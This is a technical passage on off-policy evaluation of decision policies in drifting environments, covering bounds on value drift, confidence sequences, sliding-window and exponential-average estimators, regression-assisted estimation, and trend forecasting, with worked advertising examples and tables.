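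Again, a rule that ignores the data satisfies the guarantee equally well. It keeps the safe policy with probability 0.95 and otherwise deploys any policy at all, so satisfying the guarantee gives no reason to think that the new policy is better.

The algorithm has slightly more freedom if the safe policy is itself random. Suppose all visitors are alike, and the safe policy shows A to 80% of them and B to the rest. If only A gets clicks in the future, any lower share of A is worse, and if only B gets clicks, any higher share of A is worse. The algorithm can therefore lower the share at most 5% of the time and raise it at most 5% of the time, so it must leave the policy unchanged at least 90% of the time.

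### Limiting how fast the value can move

The simplest restriction is to assume that the value changes by at most L from one episode to the next. Then J_{n+k} lies within Lk of J_n. Even if we knew J_n exactly, we would still be uncertain by Lk in either direction, because the value could rise or fall by L in every episode. The earlier proof applies again, with this band in place of the whole range. If the band lies inside the possible range, a valid interval must have an expected width of at least (1−α) × 2Lk.

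In the drifting advertising example, the new policy's value fell from 0.46 to 0.06 over 10,000 visits, or by 0.00004 per visit. If the analyst knows today's value exactly and assumes that it will never change faster than this, the value 1,000 visits later lies between 0.02 and 0.10. After 10,000 visits, the range is 0 to 0.46, which is too wide to be very informative.

With the same kind of assumption, we can tell which policy will be better for a while. The two policies are equally good when B's click rate, now 0.05, equals A's rate of 0.1. If A's rate stays constant and B's changes by at most 0.00005 per visit, B needs at least 1,000 visits to catch up, and the logging policy is certain to remain better until then.

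In practice, the analyst must estimate today's value, so the interval needs a half-width of Lk plus an allowance for sampling error. More data reduce only the allowance for sampling error. Economists use similar intervals when an estimate may be biased and they cannot test for the bias but are willing to bound it. In *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, Freeman (2026) calculates how much allowing for this bias reduces an analyst's ability to detect real differences. Even without sampling error, such an interval is certain to exclude a false value only if that value is more than twice the bias bound from the truth.

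For example, suppose that Lk is 0.04 and a new policy must beat a fixed benchmark of 0.10. A policy that will be worth 0.17 may be worth only 0.13 today. Its interval then runs from 0.09 to 0.17, which includes the benchmark. The interval is guaranteed to lie above the benchmark only if the policy's future value is above 0.18. The interval is just as wide even if the environment turns out not to drift at all.

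### From changes in the environment to changes in value

People who know a domain may find it easier to say how fast its parts can change, such as a click rate or a motor's chance of failing. Chandak and colleagues prove a theorem that converts these maximum rates of change into a value of L for Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

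Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and a reward t steps into an episode counts γ^t times its size, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that, from one episode to the next, the expected reward of any action in any state changes by at most ε_R, and the probabilities of the next state change by at most ε_P in L1 distance. This distance is the sum of the absolute changes, so moving a probability of 0.1 from one state to another gives a distance of 0.2. Then every policy's value changes by at most

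$$L=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R$$

per episode, and by at most Lk over k episodes.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs (Supplementary Material)* writes the value as 1/(1−γ) times an average reward, with each state weighted by the discounted share of time spent there. Changing the rewards by ε_R changes the value by at most ε_R/(1−γ). Changing the transitions by ε_P changes these shares by at most γε_P/(1−γ) in total. Since no reward exceeds R_max in size, this changes the value by at most the first term of L. Adding up the changes between successive episodes gives the bound Lk.

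The square in the first term can make the bound very large. With γ = 0.99, an episode is roughly equivalent to 100 undiscounted steps, and a wrong transition at any of them can affect the rewards of about 100 later steps. With R_max = 1, the theorem multiplies ε_R by 100 but ε_P by 9,900. Values can range from −100 to 100. To keep the bound on the change over 1,000 episodes to 2, or 1% of this range, the transition probabilities can change by only about 0.0000002 per episode in L1 distance, even if the rewards stay constant. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the value can still fluctuate wildly unless the limits are so small that the problem is effectively stationary.

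When each episode has only one decision, a changed transition has no later steps to affect, so L simplifies to ε_R. However, the theorem assumes that episodes always start from the same distribution of states, which excludes a change in who visits a website. If this distribution can also change by up to ε_0 in L1 distance per episode, L increases by ε_0R_max/(1−γ).

### Is the bound too pessimistic?

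Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the value changes by exactly as much as the theorem allows, to show that the bound is not large merely because the proof is crude. The expected reward in the starting state falls from 1 to 0.8, the transition probabilities change by 0.2, and the value falls by 0.2. But the example sets γ = 0, so only the first reward counts and the theorem multiplies the change in transitions by zero. The example therefore does not test the factor 1/(1−γ)².

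A chain of two states does test it. Each step in the first state earns +1 and each step in the second earns −1. Nothing ever leaves the second state. Let γ = 0.99, and suppose that at first the chain never leaves the first state either, so its value is 100. Then the transitions change by ε in L1 distance, which gives the chain a probability of ε/2 of moving to the second state at each step. Solving for the new value shows that it has fallen by

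$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon/2\bigr)}.$$

| Change in transitions (ε) | New value | Actual fall | Theorem's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | 0.985 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 33.8 | 66.2 | 99 |
| 0.1 | −66.4 | 166.4 | 990 |

For the smallest change, the actual fall almost equals the bound, so the factor 1/(1−γ)² reflects a real loss of value. With a change of 0.01, the chain leaves the good state only about once in 200 steps, yet the change removes two thirds of the value. For larger changes the bound becomes loose, and in the last row it is almost five times the range of possible values.

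Lobel and Parr (2024) explain the difference in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simulation lemma is a standard bound on how much a policy's value can differ between two similar environments. Its usual proof lets every step misplace a further ε/2 of the probability, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two state distributions, which is at least (1−ε/2)^t after t steps. This gives an exact bound, and they show that a two-state chain like this one reaches it. After rescaling to rewards between −1 and 1, their bound for ε = 0.01 is the same 66.2. The older bound is the best linear approximation to theirs for small changes.

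Researchers still use the linear form. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr and argues that better results must come from a better way of learning the simulator, because a tighter analysis of the same bound would gain little.

The exact limit can also help with drift over many episodes. If the transitions change by at most 0.0001 per episode, they change by at most 0.01 over 100 episodes. The theorem then allows a fall of 99, but the exact limit allows only 66.2. Even with the exact limit, the forecast has to allow for the loss of two thirds of the chain's value through changes that would each be almost impossible to detect. Chandak and colleagues' method, SPIN, therefore assumes that the value series itself follows a smooth trend.

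### Why the logs cannot supply the limit

Estimating L from the logs cannot show that a limit on future drift is correct, because the same logs could come from an environment that will keep drifting slowly or from one that is about to jump.

Even the limit on past changes is hard to establish. Suppose a policy's value is 0.3 on every visit except one, when it is 1. The largest change between neighbouring visits is then 0.7, but the exception adds at most one click to a log of 10,000 visits. Statisticians who estimate curves face the same difficulty. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) explains that the width of a confidence band must depend on the curve's smoothness, which cannot be learned from the data because a rough curve can look smooth. Freeman calls the impossibility of learning such a bound from the data "fundamental".

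Logs can still show that a proposed limit is too small. If the value clearly fell by 0.04 over 1,000 visits, it changed by an average of 0.00004 per visit, so L must have been at least that large. Using this figure for the future assumes that the environment will not start to change faster.

Recent work on bandits shows that new data do not entirely remove the need for a limit on the shift. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns from the results. In the offline-to-online version, the learner starts with old logs, and the averages may have shifted since. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, assume that the learner knows an upper limit V on each option's shift. They call this assumption "information-theoretically necessary" because,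 without prior knowledge of the shift, no method can use the logs to do uniformly better than one that learns only from new data.

A proof by Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, compares two environments with identical logs, in which option 1 looks slightly better than option 2. Option 1 is still better in the first environment, but option 2 has become better in the second. To benefit from the logs in the first environment, a learner must rarely try option 2. It then collects too little evidence to notice the change in the second environment, and does much worse there than a learner without logs. The result holds even if the logs are infinitely large. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, prove a similar result for studies that try to identify the best option with a chosen level of confidence, as some clinical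 trials do.

The learner in these results can at least ignore the logs and start again, but an analyst doing off-policy evaluation has only the logs and so needs an assumption even more.

A valid limit V can also be too loose to help. Li, Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee in which logged observations of an inferior option count in proportion to 1 − 3ω/Δ, or not at all if this is negative. Δ is the gap between that option and the best one, and ω is V plus the amount by which the old average exceeds the new one. If the gap is 0.3, as in many of their simulations, and no shift has occurred, the observations count in full with V = 0, count half with V = 0.05, and do not count with V = 0.1 or more. In the simulations, a larger V also made the method worse, though never worse than a standard method that ignored the logs.

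The direction of a shift matters as well as its size. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes three environments that have the same distribution of logs and satisfy the same limit on the total shift. In one of them a single fixed action is always best, while in the other two the learner has to find out which way a hidden shift went. Direction also matters in the advertising example, where a change of 0.05 in A's click rate moves the evaluation policy's value by 0.01, but the same change in B's moves it by 0.04, because the policy shows B four times as often. Separate limits for A and B can therefore give a narrower interval than one limit for both.

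Han and colleagues also show how to estimate the limit when it isn't known beforehand. Their method compares the old data with new observations and updates the limit as more arrive. This requires first running something in the new environment, which estimating from old logs is meant to avoid.

### The objection that real environments are not adversarial

The proof requires only that the guarantee cover every environment, including those that change abruptly, for no particular reason, once the logs end. A forecast is therefore judged by the worst possible future even when no opponent is there to cause it, and most websites and hospitals do not face such an opponent.

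To call adversarial environments unrealistic is to make an assumption about the structure of the domain. The assumption may well be true, but it is too vague for an analyst to calculate an interval from, because it doesn't specify which futures are excluded. If the assumption is instead that the click rate changes by at most 0.01 per week, an analyst who knows today's rate can conclude that the rate in four weeks will be within 0.04 of it. Other people can then check the assumption against past records and what they know about the business.

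Some systems are hard to predict even without an opponent. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes chaotic systems, which follow fixed rules but in which small differences grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, an initial error of 0.1% exceeds 100% after ten days, and halving the initial error gains only one more day. Even a regular cycle is hard to predict far ahead if the forecaster has its length slightly wrong. An error of 1% in its length puts the forecast half a cycle out after 50 cycles.

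Another reply is that sudden collapses are possible but improbable. An analyst can express this by assigning each future a probability and requiring 95% coverage on average across them. The resulting intervals can be narrow, but the coverage guarantee depends on the assumed probabilities. Even if those are right, the intervals may almost always miss the true value in a future the analyst considered unlikely, just as the doctor's statements could be wrong for every patient under 25.

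The knowledge that justifies an assumption often comes from outside the logs. Chandak and colleagues suggest that performance is likely to change gradually as a robot's motor friction increases or its battery loses capacity. They exclude physical damage, upgraded sensors and completely new tasks, all of which can cause a sudden change in performance. An engineer can use records from other robots to estimate how fast batteries wear out, and can check a maintenance log for replaced sensors.

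In e-commerce, Shimizu and colleagues rely on seasonal, weekly and holiday effects that occur in both the logs and the future. A shop with several years of records can check whether its past Decembers resembled one another, but it must still assume the next one will resemble them.

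## Bounding the value over the logged period and at its end

An analyst can bound a policy's average value over the logged period, (J_1 + … + J_n)/n, without assuming anything about drift. The average includes only episodes that already have data, so the bound holds however the value changed between them.

Hoeffding's interval covers this average if the episodes are independent and the analyst fixes their number in advance. Both conditions often fail in practice. Many logging policies are updated with data from earlier visitors, which makes the records dependent, and analysts often check results as they come in. A *confidence sequence* handles both problems. It is a series of intervals, one after each round, and with probability at least 1−α, all of them contain their targets. An analyst can therefore stop at any moment, even because the result looks good, and the latest interval is still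 valid.

### Betting against a value

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, describe the construction as gambling. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each new record against the claim that the policy's value is v. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar, whatever the strategy. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever exceeds 1/α dollars is then at most α. With α = 0.05, for example, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding more than twenty dollars. The confidence sequence consists of the values of v for which the gambler's wealth has not yet exceeded 1/α dollars.

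Karampatziakis and his co-authors assume that every round has the same distribution. With drift, a fair bet in round i depends on J_i, so the gambler's wealth depends on the whole list J_1, …, J_t, not just its average. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore use a different process, in which these values matter only through their sum.

Let Y_i be the importance weight in round i times the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Given everything logged before round i, the expected value of Y_i is J_i. The running total

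$$M_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(Y_i-J_i)$$

therefore has an expected change of zero in every round, which makes it a *martingale*. This is true even if J_i differs in every round and the logging policy keeps changing.

The next step limits how far M_t can rise. Let Ŷ_i be the average of the weighted rewards before round i, capped at 1, and let V_t be the sum of (Y_i − Ŷ_i)² up to round t. For any λ between 0 and 1, the process

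$$\exp\bigl(\lambda M_t-\psi(\lambda)V_t\bigr),\qquad \psi(\lambda)=-\ln(1-\lambda)-\lambda,$$

starts at 1, and its expected value never rises. The proof uses the inequality exp(λy − ψ(λ)y²) ≤ 1 + λy, which holds whenever y is at least −1. The difference Y_i − Ŷ_i meets this condition because Y_i is never negative and Ŷ_i is at most 1. Ville's inequality then applies, and rearranging it gives, with probability at least 1−α and for every t at once,

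$$\frac{J_1+\dots+J_t}{t}\;\ge\;\frac{Y_1+\dots+Y_t}{t}-\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\psi(\lambda)V_t}{\lambda t}.$$

Any λ chosen in advance gives a valid bound, but each one is narrow only for a certain range of V_t. Waudby-Smith and colleagues combine many values of λ into one explicit formula. Let V̄_t be the larger of V_t and 1, and let

$$\ell_t=2\ln(\ln\bar V_t+1)+\ln(1.65/\alpha).$$

Then, again for every t at once with probability at least 1−α,

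$$\frac{J_1+\dots+J_t}{t}\;\ge\;\frac{Y_1+\dots+Y_t}{t}-\frac{\sqrt{2.13\,\ell_t\bar V_t+1.76\,\ell_t^2}+1.33\,\ell_t^2}{t}.$$

A parallel formula in the same paper has ℓ_t instead of ℓ_t² in the last term, which would make the interval slightly narrower. To get an upper bound, the analyst applies the formula to the weight times (1 − reward) and subtracts the result from 1.

The bound requires rewards between 0 and 1, recorded action probabilities and the support condition in every round. The analyst does not need to know the largest possible weight, and the logging policy may learn from the past. A doubly robust version is narrower when rewards are easy to predict, provided that each prediction uses only earlier rounds. The paper covers rounds with a single decision, but the proof of the lower bound requires only that Y_i is never negative and has a conditional mean of at most 1. It therefore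 also works for whole episodes with returns between 0 and 1, although long episodes can make V_t very large.

In the drifting advertising example, an error probability of 0.025 on each side gives an interval from about 0.21 to 0.33 after 10,000 visits, compared with 0.21 to 0.31 from Hoeffding's inequality. Neither interval includes the policy's current value of 0.06.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues also simulated an abrupt change after 1,000 rounds. A betting sequence designed for a constant value stopped covering the running average after the change, while their sequence for changing values continued to cover it.

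### What the average is conditional on

In these bounds, J_i is the expected reward in round i, given everything logged before it, if the evaluation policy chose the action only in that round. The target therefore depends partly on chance. Suppose a popular link brings a crowd of students to a site on Monday, and their friends follow on Tuesday. Tuesday's values are then averages over the visitors expected after such a Monday, not over a typical Tuesday's visitors. A different Monday would have led to a different running average, and the interval does not account for that variation.

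Under passive drift, the running average is what we would have expected the evaluation policy to earn with the visitors who came. Under active drift, the interval still covers the average of the one-round values, but not what the policy would have earned if it had run throughout.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues use the same method to compare two policies directly, testing whether one has been better than the other on average so far. In their simulation, one policy was temporarily ahead several times, but its average lead first became positive in round 2,037, and the test detected this shortly afterwards. In the drifting advertising example, such a test would correctly find that the new policy was better on average, even though the old one is better now.

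*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* uses these confidence sequences to choose among several policies. It divides the error probability equally among the policies and eliminates one when its upper bound falls below another's lower bound. The paper applies this method to an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, which compared eight ways of discouraging people from sharing misinformation. It eliminated two of the eight after about 1,000 users, and three remained at the end.

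The paper assumes there is no drift. With drift, the same intervals cover running averages, so the remaining policies would include the one with the best average so far. That policy may no longer be the best, and a policy eliminated early might have to return to the list later.

### Averaging only recent episodes

To estimate J_n, the value at the end of the logs, an analyst can average only the last m weighted returns. Suppose that the value changes by at most L per episode, as in the previous section. If it moves steadily in one direction at this rate, the average lags behind J_n by L(m−1)/2, or about Lm/2. If each weighted return has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average is σ/√m. A longer window reduces the noise but increases the lag, and the sum of the two errors is

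$$\frac{Lm}{2}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

$$m^*=\left(\frac{\sigma}{L}\right)^{2/3},$$

and a total error of 1.5 × σ^(2/3) × L^(1/3). With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.0001, the best window is about 292 episodes and the error is about 0.044, however long the logs are.

The table gives results for other windows when the value drifts steadily at this rate. Its last column gives the coverage of an ordinary 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average and ignores drift.

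| Window | Drift error | Noise | Sum | Coverage of ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 95% |
| 292 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.044 | 92% |
| 600 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 69% |
| 1,200 | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.074 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.250 | 0.007 | 0.257 | 0% |

The total error changes little for windows between 100 and 600 episodes, but coverage falls quickly once the window is longer than the best one. The analyst can keep 95% coverage by adding the drift error to the half-width. The best window is then longer, about 458 episodes, because the noise's standard error is now multiplied by 1.96. The half-width is 0.069, with 0.046 from noise and 0.023 from drift.

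The error is proportional to the cube root of L, so halving the error requires the drift per episode to be eight times slower. If the environment changes with calendar time, a site with ten times the traffic has a tenth of the drift per visit, and its error is about 2.2 times smaller. Keeping logs for ten times as long does not reduce the error, because the drift per visit stays the same.

In the drifting advertising example, L is 0.00004 and σ is about 0.45 near the end, so the best window is about 500 visits. Its average would be about 0.07, with a standard error of 0.02, which is much closer to the true value of 0.06 than the full average of 0.26. But the old policy is worth 0.09, and the difference of 0.03 between the two policies is no larger than the combined error from noise and drift. The window is therefore enough to show that the new policy has lost most of its earlier value, but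 not which policy is now better.

### Why a better formula cannot avoid the cube root

Comparing two environments shows that no estimator can do much better. In both, the value is constant until 292 episodes before the end. It then rises by 0.0001 per episode in one and falls by the same amount in the other, so the final values differ by about 0.058. If the noise is normally distributed with σ = 0.5, any test between the two environments gives the wrong answer at least 28% of the time in one of them.

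Any estimator of the final value can serve as such a test by checking whether the estimate is above or below the original constant. Every estimator is therefore off by at least 0.029, with probability at least 28%, in at least one of the two environments. Repeating the argument with other values of σ and L gives an unavoidable error proportional to σ^(2/3)L^(1/3), so only the constant in front can improve. More data from before the change would not help, because the two environments were identical then.

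Published lower bounds for learning under drift are less complete. In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) prove that when estimating weighted averages of past means, the noise part of the error cannot shrink faster than the amount of independent data allows. This lower bound does not cover drift. They know of no general lower bound for drifting data with dependent observations, because the best possible rate depends on the learning problem, the drift and the dependence together.

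Brock and Nagler's second paper, *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026), gives an upper bound with the same rate. If regression coefficients move by at most κ per step, the squared error is at most proportional to κ^(2/3), so the error is at most proportional to κ^(1/3).

### Sliding windows and exponential averages

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, brought the sliding window to off-policy evaluation for recommendation systems. They also proposed an exponential average, in which each weighted reward counts slightly less than the next one:

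$$\frac{1-a}{1-a^n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a^{\,n-i}\,Y_i .$$

The decay rate a lies between 0 and 1, and values closer to 1 keep old data for longer. For long logs, the drift error is at most La/(1−a) and the variance is σ²(1−a)/(1+a).

Jagerman and colleagues choose the window that minimizes the squared drift error plus the variance. With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.0001, the window is 368 episodes and the root mean squared error is at most 0.032. An exponential average whose data are on average 184 episodes old has the same variance and almost the same limit on its drift error, so the choice between the two makes little difference in the worst case.

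Their variance formula assumes that σ stays constant, on the grounds that importance weights contribute more to the variance than rewards do. But in the drifting advertising example, σ falls from 1.25 to 0.40 as clicks on B become rarer, even though the weights stay the same.

The researchers tested the estimators on data from the music site LastFM and the bookmarking site Delicious. In each round, a policy chose among 25 items, only one of which the user had listened to or bookmarked. The researchers divided the users into ten groups and created an artificial user whose tastes moved from one group's to the next, either gradually or abruptly. The logging policy chose a random item 20% of the time. At each point, they found the true value of ten candidate policies by running each for 20,000 simulated rounds. The table gives the square root of each estimator's mean squared error.

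| Data | Change | Plain average | Sliding window | Exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | Gradual | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| LastFM | Abrupt | 0.088 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| LastFM | None | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| Delicious | Gradual | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Delicious | Abrupt | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Delicious | None | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

With gradual change, the new estimators cut the error by about 40–50%. They also helped after abrupt changes, which violate the assumption that the rate of change is limited. Without drift, they were somewhat worse than the plain average because they gave up useful data.

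The researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest error against the true values, so these results show what well-chosen settings can achieve. The best windows were 10,000 rounds for LastFM and 50,000 for Delicious. An analyst with only logs can't choose settings this way, because the true values are unknown. The study reports only errors, with no confidence intervals.

Jagerman and colleagues estimate L from the logs by dividing the change in a moving average over the last 30,000 to 100,000 rounds by the number of rounds. They then recalculate the best window as new data arrive. This made the estimators more accurate when nothing changed, but the rule needed another setting, a multiplier on the squared drift error. The mean squared error corresponds to a multiplier of 1, but the tuned values for the window were 0.00005 and 0.00001, which make the window 27 and 46 times as long for the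 same estimate of L. The worst-case formula was therefore far too cautious in these experiments, and only comparison with the true values showed by how much.

### Using old data only to predict

Old data can be useful without entering the average directly. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) fit a reward predictor to old data and then correct it with recent data. They borrowed the idea from survey sampling, where a statistician may combine last year's census with a small new survey.

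They assume that rewards change only at known times, such as the start of each week, and stay constant in between. If r̂ is a predictor fitted to earlier periods and the current period has n records, the estimate is

$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\hat r(x,a)\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\bigl(R_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\bigr).$$

This is the doubly robust formula from the first section, with the predictor from old data and the corrections from new data. The corrections remove the predictor's error on average, however outdated the predictor is. If p(x) is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from current records, or from older ones if the mix of visitors has not changed.

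Suppose old advertising logs led to predicted click rates of 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, but B's click rate is now 0.05. The first part of the formula gives 0.26. Among 1,000 new visits, about 200 show B, each with a weight of 4 and an average prediction error of −0.25. The correction is therefore 200 × 4 × (−0.25)/1,000 = −0.2, and the estimate is 0.26 − 0.2 = 0.06, the correct value.

An outdated predictor can still add noise. In this example, the standard error is 0.018, versus 0.013 for plain importance sampling on the same 1,000 visits. Liu and colleagues therefore replace r̂ with b₀ + b₁r̂ and fit b₀ and b₁ to the new data by weighted least squares. With enough data, the coefficients here approach b₀ = 0.125 and b₁ = −0.25. These values turn the old predictions into the correct rates of 0.1 and 0.05, and the standard error falls slightly below that of plain importance sampling.

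This *regression-assisted* estimator includes several familiar estimators as special cases. Setting both coefficients to zero gives importance sampling, and setting b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1 gives the doubly robust estimate. Fitting b₀ and setting b₁ = 0 gives the version of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights.

Fitting the coefficients on the same data introduces a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Liu and colleagues prove that the interval of 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the estimate has coverage approaching 95% as the number of new records grows, but they do not guarantee coverage for a small sample.

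They tested this on two recommendation problems. The first used a YouTube classification dataset, with rewards that followed noisy sine waves over time. The second used MovieLens film ratings from 24 periods of 60 days each, ending in November 2019. Filtering left about 2,000 active users, and the reward for recommending a genre was the user's average rating for it in that period. A random policy collected the data, and they measured coverage as the share of periods in which the interval contained the true value.

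Regression-assisted estimation, importance sampling on the current period alone, and the estimate with an uncorrected old predictor all produced intervals that reached the intended 95% coverage. The regression-assisted intervals were the narrowest. Sliding-window intervals did not reach 95% coverage. On MovieLens, adding even one earlier period to the window made the interval invalid, because its width reflected noise but not drift.

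The MovieLens test favours methods that use a predictor. Each user has one fixed average rating per genre and period, so a perfect predictor would remove all noise from the corrections. In the advertising example, clicks are random even when the click rate is known exactly, which is why the gain from using a predictor is so small.

Liu and colleagues also tried ten-step episodes in a simulated decision tree, with only 10 logged episodes per period. Their lower bounds again had good coverage and were tight, but 10 episodes are too few to rely on a large-sample guarantee in other settings.

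If the value also drifts within the current period, the average of the corrections lags behind the value, as an average over a window does. A good predictor still helps because it lowers σ. By the cube-root formula, halving σ reduces the combined error by 37% if the analyst also shortens the window.

### Separating noise from drift

In their two 2026 papers, Brock and Nagler give a more general theory of these trade-offs. They study *weighted risk minimization*, which fits a model by minimizing a weighted sum of its past losses, usually with more weight on recent data. Sliding windows and exponential averages are the simplest cases, where the model is a single number and the loss is squared error.

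In *Fast Rates*, Brock and Nagler split the error on the next observation into two parts. The *learning error* is the gap between the fitted model and the best model for the weighted past. The *drift error* is the gap between that best model and the best model for the next observation. For a sliding window, the learning error corresponds to the noise of σ/√m, and the drift error to the lag of up to Lm/2.

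The learning error depends on the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared averaging weights. This equals m for a window of m episodes, and about 368 for the exponential average described earlier. Brock and Nagler's bound on the learning error covers a whole class of weightings, so it still holds if the analyst uses the data to choose among them. It also allows dependence between observations, provided the dependence fades quickly enough. But the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it shows how the error scales without giving an interval.

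The drift error depends only on the environment and the chosen weights. After a sudden change, for example, a window can safely include everything since the change. Going back further reduces noise but adds observations from the old environment. If the value jumped by Δ exactly d episodes ago, a window of m ≥ d episodes has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\Delta^2\left(1-\frac dm\right)^2.$$

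With σ = 0.5, d = 400 and a jump of 0.05, the best window is about 457 episodes, slightly more than the 400 since the change. Compared with using only those 400, it lowers the root mean squared error only from 0.0250 to 0.0242. If the jump was smaller than about 0.018 and the earlier record is very long, keeping all the data is better. A change-point test can therefore detect a real change that is too small to justify discarding any data.

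*Beyond Discrepancy* examines how to measure the drift. Earlier theory often used the *discrepancy*, the largest change in expected loss over all models under consideration. For linear regression, Brock and Nagler show that the discrepancy grows when observations become noisier, even if the best model stays the same. In off-policy evaluation, a site that started showing B less often could make the weighted returns noisier without changing the evaluation policy's value. An analyst who relied on the discrepancy might then discard old data unnecessarily.

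Their alternative measures how far the best model moves. A small movement increases the expected loss only in proportion to its square, so this measure allows longer windows. With one coefficient, κ = 0.0001 and constants ignored, the suggested window is about 464 observations, compared with about 100 using the discrepancy.

An analyst can estimate the noise from the spread of the weighted returns in the window, but not the drift error, which depends on recent changes that are hard to detect. Brock and Nagler write that the drift error reflects "unknowable aspects" of how the data arise.

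They also note that choosing weights from data requires either more information about the target period or an assumption, such as that the recent past resembles it. An analyst can try different windows on earlier parts of the log, but the window that works best there will suit the current environment only if the environment is still changing about as fast as it was then.

Reporting the two parts of an interval separately is therefore useful. In the earlier interval with a half-width of 0.069, the 0.046 for noise comes from the data and the 0.023 for drift comes from the assumed limit L. If the value can change twice as fast as L allows, the allowance for drift should double to 0.046.

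## Forecasting the value from a trend

The bounds in the previous section treat past drift as a source of error. An analyst who believes that the policy's value follows a trend can instead use the drift to predict future values. The analyst estimates the policy's value series, fits a curve to it, and extends the curve to the episode of interest.

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, fit the curve by least squares. Let Y be the list of estimates for periods 1 to n, and let φ(i) be a row of chosen functions of the time i, known as a *basis*. For a straight line, φ(i) = (i, 1). Stacking the rows for all n periods gives a matrix Φ, and the forecast for k periods after the logs end is

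$$\hat J_{n+k}=\phi(n+k)\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top\,Y.$$

The forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates, with weights that depend only on the timing and the basis. When a straight line is fitted to ten periods to forecast the eleventh, the weights rise in equal steps from −0.20 for the oldest period to 0.40 for the newest, and they add up to 1. The oldest periods have negative weights because a lower value long ago implies a larger rise since then. Sliding windows and exponential averages have no negative weights, so their forecasts always stay within the range of the past estimates. They also cannot predict that a steadily improving policy will overtake one that has always been ahead of it.

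In the drifting advertising example, the new policy's average value falls from 0.44 in the first block of 1,000 visits to 0.08 in the tenth. A straight line through the ten blocks predicts 0.04 for the next block, with a standard error of 0.016 and a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.07. If the decline continues, the old policy will be worth 0.085 in that block, which is above the interval. The average over a recent window did not show which policy was better.

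The forecast does better because it relies on a stronger assumption. If the trend is a straight line, even the oldest blocks help to determine its slope. For long logs, the standard error one period ahead is about 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one period's estimate. This error shrinks towards zero as the logs grow, which does not happen if the analyst assumes only a limit on the rate of change.

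### Wrong trend shapes

The linear trend in the example cannot hold for long. For the twelfth block it predicts a value of 0.00, but clicks on A alone would give a value of 0.02. For the twentieth it predicts −0.32 clicks per visit, which is impossible.

The usual standard error does not reflect this problem. For a line fitted to n periods with equal, independent noise, it is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{(n+k-\bar\imath)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(i-\bar\imath)^2}},\qquad \bar\imath=\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

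The first term under the root comes from uncertainty about the line's height, and the second from uncertainty about its slope. For ten periods, the table gives the standard errors for the line, a plain average and a quadratic curve.

| Fitted shape | One period ahead | Ten periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (plain average) | 0.32σ | 0.32σ |
| Straight line | 0.68σ | 1.63σ |
| Quadratic | 1.18σ | 8.94σ |

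Each row is correct only if the true trend has the shape in the first column. The plain average has the smallest standard error even when the value is falling quickly, because that error is calculated as if the value were constant. Similarly, the interval around a straight line does not account for the possibility that the trend is not straight.

Even slight curvature in the trend can make a straight-line forecast badly wrong. Suppose the true value in period i is a straight line plus 0.05σ(i − 5.5)². Over the ten logged periods, the best-fitting line is never more than 0.6σ from the true values, and a standard 5% test would detect the curvature only about a fifth of the time. But the line's forecast is off by 1.1σ one period ahead and by 10.1σ ten periods ahead. The nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 64% of the time one period ahead, and almost never ten periods ahead.

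Fitting a quadratic removes this error, but it makes the interval ten periods ahead more than five times as wide. The interval is still valid only if the trend is quadratic or simpler. Adding more functions weakens the assumption but makes the forecast noisier, and the analyst has to choose how many to use without data from the future.

### Prognosticator

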